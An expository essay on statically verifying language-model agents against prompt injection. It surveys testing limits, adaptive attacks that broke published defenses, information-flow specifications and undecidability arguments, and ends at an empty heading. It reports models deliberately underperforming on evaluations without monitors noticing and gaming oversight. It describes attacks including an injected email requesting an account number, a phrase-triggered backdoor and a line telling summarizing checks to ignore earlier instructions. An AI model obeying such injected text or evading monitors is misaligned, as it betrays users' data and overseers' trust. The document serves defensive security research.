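# Static Verification of Behavioral Vulnerabilities in Language Models

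## What would be verified, and why testing does not settle it

Static verification of a language model means proving how the model, or a system built on it, will behave in every case within a stated set, by analyzing the system itself instead of sampling its outputs. The idea comes from software engineering, where people sometimes prove that a program can never reach certain bad states. For language models, the aim is to rule out behavioral vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in what a model does on some input, such as obeying an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. Developers mostly look for these weaknesses by testing, but a proof is desirable because an attacker needs only one input that the testers missed.

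### Models, agents and an email assistant

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model computes p_θ(next token | all tokens so far), where θ stands for the weights. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again until the response is complete. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and anyone who has them can compute the probabilities for any given input. But there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible emails of a thousand tokens.

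An agent is a model connected to tools by ordinary software. The software assembles a text from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs, then runs the model on it. If the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a call to a function that sends email, the software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model only produces text, and it affects the outside world only when a program acts on that text.

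Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, can see the user's calendar and a private account number, and can send messages. The user asks it to answer a colleague who wants to meet on Thursday, so it has to read the colleague's email, check the calendar and write back. But anyone who knows the user's address can also get text to the assistant by sending an email, and the assistant has both information worth stealing and a way to send it out. The threat model, meaning what an attacker can control and observe, is modest because the attacker can write emails but cannot change the weights, the developer's instructions or the software.

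An email to this assistant might say that company policy requires every meeting reply to quote the recipient's account number. If the assistant complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act on instructions that its user or developer did not give. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar attack on a commercial product. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, hidden text in an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything.

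In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which try to defeat the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which try to defeat the intent of the user. One of the paper's successful jailbreaks presents a request for notes on making "disruptive materials" as research for a spy thriller.

A backdoor is behavior hidden in a model's weights that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Suppose someone tampered with the training data of the email assistant's model so that it handles mail correctly until a message contains a certain nonsense phrase, then copies the account number into its next reply. This attacker needs more power than the one who only writes emails, because they have to tamper with the data before the developer deploys the model.

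### Static and dynamic analysis

Dynamic analysis runs a program on chosen inputs and observes the result. Static analysis examines the program without running it and draws conclusions about all of its possible runs. For example, suppose a program asks for a whole number n and computes 1/(n − 7,341). A tester who tries ten thousand random numbers between one and a billion will almost certainly see no crash, but anyone who reads the code can see that it divides by zero when n is 7,341.

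A static verifier takes a system and a specification, which is an exact statement of a property, and either certifies that the system has the property or declines to. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Tools built to give guarantees usually keep soundness and give up some completeness. A strict type checker, for example, will reject a program that tries to add a number to a person's name, even if that line is in a branch that never runs. Programmers accept such false alarms because they can then trust the checker when it approves a program.

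Even a sound certificate covers only a specific property, over specific inputs and under specific assumptions. Suppose a verifier shows that the email assistant never reveals the account number in response to any email of up to fifty tokens, provided that the mail software works as documented. The result does not cover an email of fifty-one tokens or a bug in the mail software. An exact definition of injection resistance also has to allow for cases where the user wants the number sent to a bank.

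An analyst of the email assistant has three things to inspect.

- **The weights** determine the model's response to any text at all. A proof about them would be the most general result, and it is also the hardest to get, since the weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.
- **The prompts** are the developer's written instructions, together with the templates that fix where an incoming email goes. Reading them can reveal that a template pastes the email in directly after the instructions with nothing to mark where it begins. It cannot reveal what the model will then do.
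- **The pipeline** is the surrounding software that fetches mail, runs the model and executes tool calls. This is ordinary code, and the established methods of program analysis apply to it. If the code contains no path by which the account number can reach the send function, the number cannot leave by that route whatever the model outputs, a fact that some agent architectures exploit.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

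Random testing can put a statistical bound on a system's failure rate. If the system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. If 3,000 random tests all pass, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

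This bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution that the tests came from. Security depends on the worst input an attacker can send, and attackers choose their inputs. The assistant with the nonsense-phrase backdoor would pass 3,000 tests on ordinary email, or three million, because its failure rate on ordinary email is close to zero. Yet the attack works every time for someone who knows the phrase. Running more tests of this kind makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not limit how bad the worst case can be.

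The calculation also assumes that the tester can tell a failure from a success. At this scale the judge is usually another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are themselves vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

The software developer Simon Willison raised the problem within days of the first public discussion of prompt injection. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection by correcting the command's syntax, but English has no formal syntax to correct. If a filter caught 99% of attacks, someone would eventually find an input in the remaining 1%, since anyone who can write a sentence can look for one. Willison also worried that each new version of a model may interpret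 the same prompt in a subtly different way, so developers would have to repeat their tests.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how far ordinary testing can mislead, using twelve published or commercial defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic search program with a small computing budget. The team then attacked each defense with methods tuned to it.

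The attacks came from four families. Three were automated and repeated the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them against the defended system, keeping what worked and trying again. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to decide which tokens to change. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the candidates and is trained to produce more like those that scored well. The search attack keeps a population of candidates and has a language model mutate the best of them. The fourth family consisted of human attacks from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

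| Approach | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| Rewording the prompt | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on sample attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training on sample attacks | StruQ | every case tried |
| Training on sample attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
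| A separate detector model | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tried |
| A check the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The defenses were tested on different benchmarks, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The gap between old and new scores for the same defense is more informative. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based injection defenses, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for them.

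The Prompt Sandwiching defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. The winning attack left the request alone and presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete first. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarizing task, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. An attacker who knew this added a line telling any system that was summarizing the file to ignore the instructions above. Many of the injections that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

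The team compared human and automated attacks on a selected subset of cases. The search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A defense can therefore survive a strong automated attack and still fail against a person. The paper states that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust"; they can show at most that serious attempts to break it failed.

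### Recent scores

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones resist injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. In an indirect injection, the malicious instruction arrives in third-party content, as it would for the email assistant. Against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%. OpenAI published another card in October for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on that card by 鲍, gives scores of 97.13% on indirect injection and 99.99% on direct for Sol, and 95.80% and 99.79% for Luna. If the two cards used the same indirect test, Sol failed nearly fourteen times as often as Astra, which had come out a month earlier, so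 Willison's worry about starting again with every model still applies.

These are averages over attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI turned to it because the latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red is surely harder to resist than a fixed list of old attacks. But OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models against injection, so a high score partly reflects training against the same kind of attacker. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports improvement against attackers held out of training, which is better evidence that the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

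A persistent attacker can also try many times. If every attempt against Sol had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one of a hundred emails would succeed about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, as results from February 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that, for an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 25th. Probably some of the test scenarios were easy for this particular attacker to exploit and others were hard. With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so testing only there would not have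 revealed its vulnerability in the graphical interface.

### Models that recognize tests

The 3,000-test calculation assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. That assumption gets weaker as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use. OpenAI tracks verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure, and the Astra card includes examples that OpenAI flagged as such. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. That shows what Astra can do under pressure, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.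 Still, OpenAI amended the card six days after publication to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

According to the October card, as 鲍 reports it, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and they sometimes mistake the testers' obstacles for prompt injection attacks. A model may then behave cautiously for a reason that would not arise in ordinary work.

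Testing can fail this way even if the model has no intention to deceive. If test emails differ from real ones in a way that affects the output, the tester's 3,000 samples come from the wrong population. A proof about the weights would avoid this problem, because the weights don't change between testing and deployment, and a property proved for every input in a set holds for all of them, whether or not they look like tests.

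## Can injection resistance be stated exactly?

Everyday definitions of injection resistance are too loose to serve as a specification. arc42, which publishes reference material on software architecture, defines it as the degree to which a system prevents untrusted input from acting as instructions. It also cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A degree can be measured, but verification requires a condition that the email assistant either meets or breaks. The assistant should be able to meet that condition and still answer mail.

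### "Never follow instructions in data"

The simplest candidate is that the model never follows an instruction found in data, meaning any text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. This rules out obeying the email that asks for the account number, but also a lot of ordinary work. Suppose the user says, "Dana's email lists what she needs before Thursday. Please do what it asks." The assistant cannot do that without following instructions in an email. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. FIDES, the agent they built at Microsoft, blocks most of these tasks, as its security policy requires.

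One repair is to let the user delegate limited authority to a document. According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the user's task and the governing policy limit that authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) similarly allows untrusted content to guide a task but not to authorize departures from it. If Dana's email asks for both an agenda and the account number, the user's request covers only the agenda.

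Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn this idea into a formula. An action results from an indirect prompt injection when

(some instruction behind the action came from an unauthenticated source) and H(action, history, task) = 0,

where H returns 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not. When a user says "follow this recipe" and the recipe says to bake at 350°F, the source is unauthenticated but H is 1, so nothing is wrong. The formula also needs a function that identifies which inputs the model treated as instructions, and another that traces where those inputs came from. Siu and colleagues call all of these oracles. They present them as ideals that real systems can only approximate, for example with another language model as the judge. The definition is therefore only as exact as H, and H contains most of the original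 difficulty.

Even perfect oracles would leave a gap. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe website whose text tells a shopping agent to use the payment method ending in 9876. They call this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But the purchase itself serves the task and H is 1, so their formula does not count the case as an injection. Their overall definition of a secure action also allows it, because that definition omits the check on sources whenever H is 1.

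Checking whether the model obeyed an injected instruction can also raise false alarms. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers an assistant that is supposed to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send the user's availability" instead, and the assistant obeys. The injection worked, but the attacker learned nothing more than a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

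### Noninterference

A different approach ignores what the model obeyed and asks what information reached whom. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*, is the property that what an observer sees does not depend on inputs that are meant to have no influence on it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a formal version. A system starts in state s₀ and processes a sequence α of actions, each belonging to some party. A policy lists which parties may influence which others. For a party v, purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a party that may not influence v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a that v performs,

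output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a).

Here run gives the state the system reaches after a sequence, and output gives what v sees on performing a. If the equation always holds, v cannot find out by any experiment whether the deleted actions happened.

The definition covers infinitely many sequences, but a verifier does not have to check each one. Rushby states a version of Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which reduces the claim to three conditions on single steps. First, two states that look alike to a party must give that party the same outputs. Second, the two states must still look alike to that party after the same action. Third, an action by someone who may not influence the party must leave the state looking the same to that party. This reduction is a large part of why noninterference is attractive for verification.

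For secrets held in memory, such as a calendar, it is easier to compare two runs that differ only in the secret. Let view(c, m) be everything that the sender of email m receives from the assistant when the user's calendar is c. Noninterference then requires

view(c₁, m) = view(c₂, m) for all calendars c₁ and c₂ and every email m.

Because a language model's output is partly random, the two sides have to be equal as probability distributions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a probabilistic definition of this kind for a small programming language in which developers can write agents.

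Now suppose a colleague asks to meet on Thursday. The assistant accepts if the calendar is free and declines if it is full. The two views differ, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it replied correctly. An assistant that answered every email with "Thanks, your message has arrived" would satisfy it. Noninterference is also too strict when the goal is to protect the assistant's actions from outsiders. If a stranger's email may not influence anything the assistant does, the assistant can't even summarize it.

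Costa and colleagues considered noninterference for FIDES but found it too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid almost any publicly visible tool call once the agent might have read something secret. They settled for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which fixes the agent's path and requires that the public effects along it do not depend on secrets. It ignores what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of path. Dongol gives the example of an agent that sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the user's private notes. Each message is a public constant, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though the attacker learns something about the notes.

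### Declassification and its cost

Declassification weakens noninterference by listing what the system may release. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, survey many versions of the idea. In one of them, delimited release, the policy is a set of expressions called escape hatches. If two secrets give the same value for every escape hatch, an observer must see the same thing in both cases. For the assistant, the escape hatch could be free(c, t), which is true if calendar c is empty at the proposed time t. The condition becomes

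if free(c₁, t) = free(c₂, t), then view(c₁, m) = view(c₂, m).

"Thursday works" and "Thursday doesn't work" now pass. If the account number counts as a secret alongside the calendar, a reply containing it fails because no escape hatch covers it. Declassification handles the original attack correctly without defining an injection.

But the policy is harder to write than it looks. "Thursday doesn't work, but Friday does" reveals whether Friday is free, so the developer has to add an escape hatch for alternative times. The developer has to add another before the assistant is allowed to say "I'm at the dentist on Thursday." If a model extracts the time t from the email, the specification depends on that model's reading of English, so the user may have to enter the time instead.

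Limiting what each reply reveals does not limit what a series of replies reveals. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged can get the whole number by choosing different ones each time. Someone could map the user's week in the same way, by proposing a meeting in every slot. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore classify policies by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. Robust declassification, a well-known answer to the "who" question, forbids an attacker to influence what the system releases. Dongol points out that this again rejects the meeting assistant, which decides whether to send the user's availability based on the sender's email, unless the developer explicitly marks that decision as acceptable.

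*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, limits each data release to a single use, one actor, one destination, one exact payload and particular versions of the source data. The system still does not establish noninterference, and it cannot control what the recipient does with the data.

A developer can use a few general policies instead of writing one for each task, but then the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. Costa and colleagues applied three generic policies across AgentDojo. With no attacks, the success rate of a basic agent running GPT-4o fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack messaging tasks. FIDES handles the policies better, but it still dropped from 65.0% to 52.5% on banking. Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks in CaMeL, another agent design that tracks provenance, halves its success on the banking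 tasks. A more capable model does not help with a task that the policy forbids. Dongol's alternative, relative security, needs no release policy because it compares the agent with a copy whose model never obeys untrusted text.

### A score for separating instructions from data

The properties above describe a whole agent. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, try to define separation for the model alone. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) that takes an instruction s and some data d and gives a probability distribution over responses. They then take a probe x, a short request unrelated to the task, and compare what happens when it is in the data with what happens when it is in the instruction. The separation score is

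sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how different two distributions are and E averages over a chosen distribution of tasks, data and probes. A model that simply joins its two inputs into one text scores 0, because it receives the same text either way.

Nobody can compare distributions over all possible responses, so Zverev and colleagues check whether the response contains a particular word, which they call a witness. In one of their 9,160 test cases, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the response, the model almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score uses only the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases where the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data.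 For example, if a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes in the instruction and still answers 200 of those 800 when they are in the data, it scores 600/800, or 75%.

GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a plain prompt and 95.3% with the best prompt template the team found. Fine-tuning seven smaller models raised their average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when they should have fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These models are now old, but the score is still useful for comparing models, and *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to model architecture, uses the same protocol.

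The score does not work as a specification, though, because it is an average. GPT-4 scored 95.3% and still answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data. Using the worst case instead of the average does not fix this. Zverev and colleagues note that an empty probe makes no difference wherever it is placed, so even an ideal model would have a worst-case score of 0. Excluding such probes requires a definition of which strings count as instructions, which was the original problem. The score also goes up with any difference between the model's responses to the two positions, whether or not the model ignored the probe. For example, a model would score very well if it answered every probe placed in the data, but did so in French.

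### Properties of text and properties of actions

Most of these attempts fall short of an exact statement because someone has to interpret language to decide whether an action serves a task, what time an email proposes, or whether a sentence is an instruction. Judging whether a reply is harmful also depends on what the text means, and no agreed procedure always gives the right answer to such questions. Exact tests on text exist, but they usually test something other than its meaning. For example, the mail software can search every outgoing message for the digits of the account number, but an attacker can evade the search by asking for the number in words, backwards, or one digit per email.

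*LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes syntactic checks, which concern the form of an output, from semantic checks, which concern its meaning. It argues that semantic checks on outputs cannot succeed against models that are good at following instructions. It also describes "mosaic prompting", in which an attacker obtains several permissible outputs and combines them into a forbidden one.

It is much easier to check whether a message was sent to an address outside a list, because the assistant's request to send mail has a recipient field that a program can compare with the list. This is a property of an action, and it does not depend on what the message means. Some properties of actions, such as whether a purchase was sensible, also have no exact test. But tool calls have named fields with definite values, and many useful rules refer only to those.

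The rules can also use records that the software keeps about its data. One policy from Costa and colleagues allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced the call or its arguments. Another allows a message to go only to people who may read everything it draws on. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, a message based on both may go only to Bob and Carla.

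Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, describe the general class of properties that can be expressed using the requested action, its external effect and the state of the system before and after, without relying on the meaning of the model's words. The class excludes truthfulness, which depends on that meaning. A verifier can check a property in the class while assuming that the model might request any action, so the result does not depend on the weights.

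*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that security can't be properly defined by judging actions without their context, because the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. This is a fair criticism of a bare list of addresses, which would still let the account number go to a listed colleague's mailbox if an attacker had taken it over. Software can restore some of this context by reliably recording the data's provenance and permitted readers, but it can't record as reliably whether a message is what the user would have wanted.

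Strict rules about provenance also need exceptions. Costa and colleagues consider an agent that reads three emails and creates a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A rule that only trusted data may influence tool calls would forbid this. They relax the rule to let a separate model without tool access read the emails and pass on a single yes or no. The relaxed rule is still exact, but an attacker can now get an event added to the calendar.

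### Is a narrower property worth proving?

Proving that a model never wrongly follows an instruction requires an exact definition of what following one wrongly means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It argues that training a model on human preferences or written principles only moves the problem into the specification. It accepts that a narrow target, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, can be explicit, but denies that success on narrow targets adds up to a general guarantee.

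That last point seems right, and a verifier of the email assistant can accept it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that securing only what people can formally define still substantially reduces the ways an agent could exploit a system. Moon and Varshney give a reason to expect this. Many of the most serious failures, such as leaking data, making irreversible payments and deleting files, require the agent to act on something outside itself, so a rule about those actions can prevent the harm without defining an injection. This depends on what they call effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external effect passes through the interface that the rule describes.

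A narrower specification for the assistant might require that each user request lead to at most one message, that the message go only to the address the user chose, and that it contain nothing derived from the account number. These conditions would have to hold whatever emails arrive and whatever the model outputs. Software can check the first two directly. The third is harder to check because nobody can trace exactly how one part of a model's input affects its output. The software would have to treat everything the model writes after seeing the account number as derived from it, so the model would have to write replies without seeing the number.

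An assistant that met this specification would resist the account-number email however it was worded. It would also be unable to send the number to the user's bank unless the developer added a separate route. An email could still make it decline the meeting, agree to the wrong day or describe the rest of the user's week. If the calendar needs as much protection as the account number, the developer still has to write a release policy for what a reply may reveal about it.

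## Do undecidability and complexity results rule verification out?

An exact specification helps only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Several papers argue that nobody can do this for AI systems, citing theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s about the limits of computation and proof. The theorems are correct, but the email assistant may not meet their premises. Other results concern the time a check takes, since one that is possible in principle may still take longer than anyone could wait.

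### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm would be wrong about that program.

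In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result from halting to almost every property of what programs compute. Let φ_x be the function that program x computes, which is undefined on any input for which x never produces an answer. Let P be a set of such functions, for example those that never reveal the account number. If P contains at least one computable function but not all of them, then no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether φ_x is in P.

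The proof shows that anyone who could decide P could also solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives it for alignment properties in general, and it works the same way for the account number. Suppose a verifier V correctly decides, for every program, whether that program ever emails the number to anyone. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program Q that handles each incoming email in two steps:

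1. Run M on w and discard the result.
2. Email the account number to the sender.

Q reaches the second step and leaks the number exactly when M stops on w. V's verdict on Q would therefore settle whether M stops on w. Since M and w could be anything, V would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so V cannot exist. The same proof works for other properties with a different second step. If a program that never answers has the property, the second step must produce behavior that lacks it, and vice versa.

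Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more direct way to defeat V. An adversarial model contains a copy of V, runs it on the model's own code and misbehaves if V certifies it.

These arguments assume that V must give a correct answer for every program. A sound verifier that can decline to certify programs need not meet that requirement. It could decline to certify Q for every choice of M, simply because Q contains an instruction to email the number. It would then reject some harmless programs, as a strict type checker does, but Rice's theorem would not apply to it.

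The theorem also doesn't apply to a single program. A particular assistant either can leak the number or can't, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer about it. This doesn't tell us which one is right, but it means that undecidability concerns infinite collections of programs, so a proof about one assistant may be hard to find without being impossible.

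### Behavior and structure

Rice's theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. Two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs therefore have the same semantic properties. Structural properties depend on how the program is written. Gumbau Mezquita's example is the property of a Turing machine having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

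Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that some important safety properties are not semantic. Fox was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it would harm humans. Fox defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information through its output or through the process of computing it. Suppose two machines have identical outputs, but one writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone watching the memory can read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Containment therefore depends on more than a machine's outputs, so it is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem cannot show that it is undecidable.

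Other arguments might still show that containment is undecidable, and Fox suspects that it is. The distinction also doesn't help much with the email assistant, because the attacker sees its messages but not its memory, and whether those messages can ever contain the account number is a semantic question.

Structural properties are more useful as substitutes for behavioral ones. Safety is about what a system does and not about its source code, as Gumbau Mezquita writes, but the code can guarantee the behavior. For example, a program can't send the account number if its code contains no path from the number to the send function. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a sound check for such paths, because the check is allowed to reject some harmless programs.

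### Bounded models and unbounded agents

The halting problem is undecidable because a program may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. One pass through a neural network uses a limited amount of both and always ends, because each layer carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check every output. Verification is therefore decidable, but it is intractable for any realistic L because the computation would take too long.

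The same reasoning applies to a model that writes text if the software caps the length of both the prompt and the response. There are then finitely many prompts and responses, and the model assigns each response a definite probability. To rule out a response completely, a verifier can check that its probability is zero or that the sampling software never selects it.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can compute anything a Turing machine can, provided they can keep writing. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a 2021 construction by Pérez and colleagues in which the transformer takes one writing step for each step of the Turing machine and records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues,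 2025) extended Turing-completeness to transformers that use softmax attention, the standard kind, and write out intermediate steps. With a cap on the number of steps, the same model can simulate only computations that finish within the cap, and Rice's theorem no longer applies.

The cap on the length of a single response doesn't limit an agent's whole computation, because the agent's software runs the model repeatedly and the model can save notes in a file and read them later. Melo and colleagues warn that a model that always stops can become part of an undecidable system when someone puts it in a loop. An agent with a disk is unbounded for practical purposes, although every real computer has finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so one megabit allows 2^1,000,000 states, while Melo and colleagues suggest that a useful bound would be closer to 2^80.

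They propose forcing every agent to stop, for example with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, arguing that a judge may never get to evaluate the output of a system that doesn't halt. Halting matters for properties such as "the user eventually gets an answer", but a rule about what the assistant must never do doesn't require it to stop. If the mail software checks every recipient against a list before sending anything, no single step can send mail to an unlisted address, so no sequence of steps can, even if it never ends. Rushby's unwinding conditions for noninterference work in the same way. Rice's theorem still prevents a verifier from deciding such questions for every possible agent, but the developer only has to write one agent for which the proof is easy.

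### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. Developers who can't verify arbitrary systems can start with a finite set of parts proved to have a property, and combine them only through operations proved to preserve it. Every system they build this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. Halting is the simplest example, because one layer of a network always halts and so does any finite stack of layers.

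For other properties it can be hard to find operations that are both safe and useful. Suppose the property is that a text does not contain the digits of the account number in order. A text that contains the digits only in reverse order has this property, but reversing the text removes it. The developer must either forbid reversal or prove something stronger about the parts. It is also unclear what the parts of a language model would be. Training adjusts all the weights together and does not produce a proof that any part of the network resists injection. Melo and colleagues leave the application to language models for future work.

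They also propose a filter that works with any model that always stops. A judge program examines each output, and if it rejects one, the software returns a fixed answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system's output is therefore always acceptable to the judge, whatever the model's weights are. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, which is easy if it only has to check a list of recipients but not if it has to assess anything that depends on what a text means.

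Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt makes verification decidable only for one machine at a time. The paper is about artificial general intelligence that rewrites its own code, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration the system might take. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. For any Turing machine, a first-order statement can describe a complete run that ends in a halt, as a grid with time along one side and memory along the other. A finite grid that fits the description exists exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the statement's negation is true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

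According to the rejoinder itself, certifying the safety of "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable, by exhaustive search", though the search may be intractable in the worst case. This concession matters more for the email assistant than Trakhtenbrot's theorem does, because the developer needs a certificate only for the version about to go into use, whose weights stay the same until the next update, and not for all possible hardware and successors.

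After an update, the developer would have to verify the assistant again. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system that stops for re-verification after every change is unavailable in the meantime and has no guarantees about later changes. Most software already works under those conditions. The objection is stronger for a system that changes itself continuously. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on how the system modifies itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property will survive the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after a change. A sound but incomplete check is still possible if the system makes only changes that it can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita also lists this option, and notes that the system must then forgo safe changes whose proofs are too complex.

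The paper's broadest claim is that every practical verifier has a blind spot that a changing system can exploit indefinitely. The proof assumes that the verifier's verdict depends only on how the system behaves on a finite set of inputs at each stage. Gumbau Mezquita then constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a correct argument against relying on tests. But the paper extends it to all verifiers that finish in finite time, on the grounds that no algorithm can finish inspecting infinitely many inputs. That step fails because a static verifier doesn't have to inspect inputs one by one.

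### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

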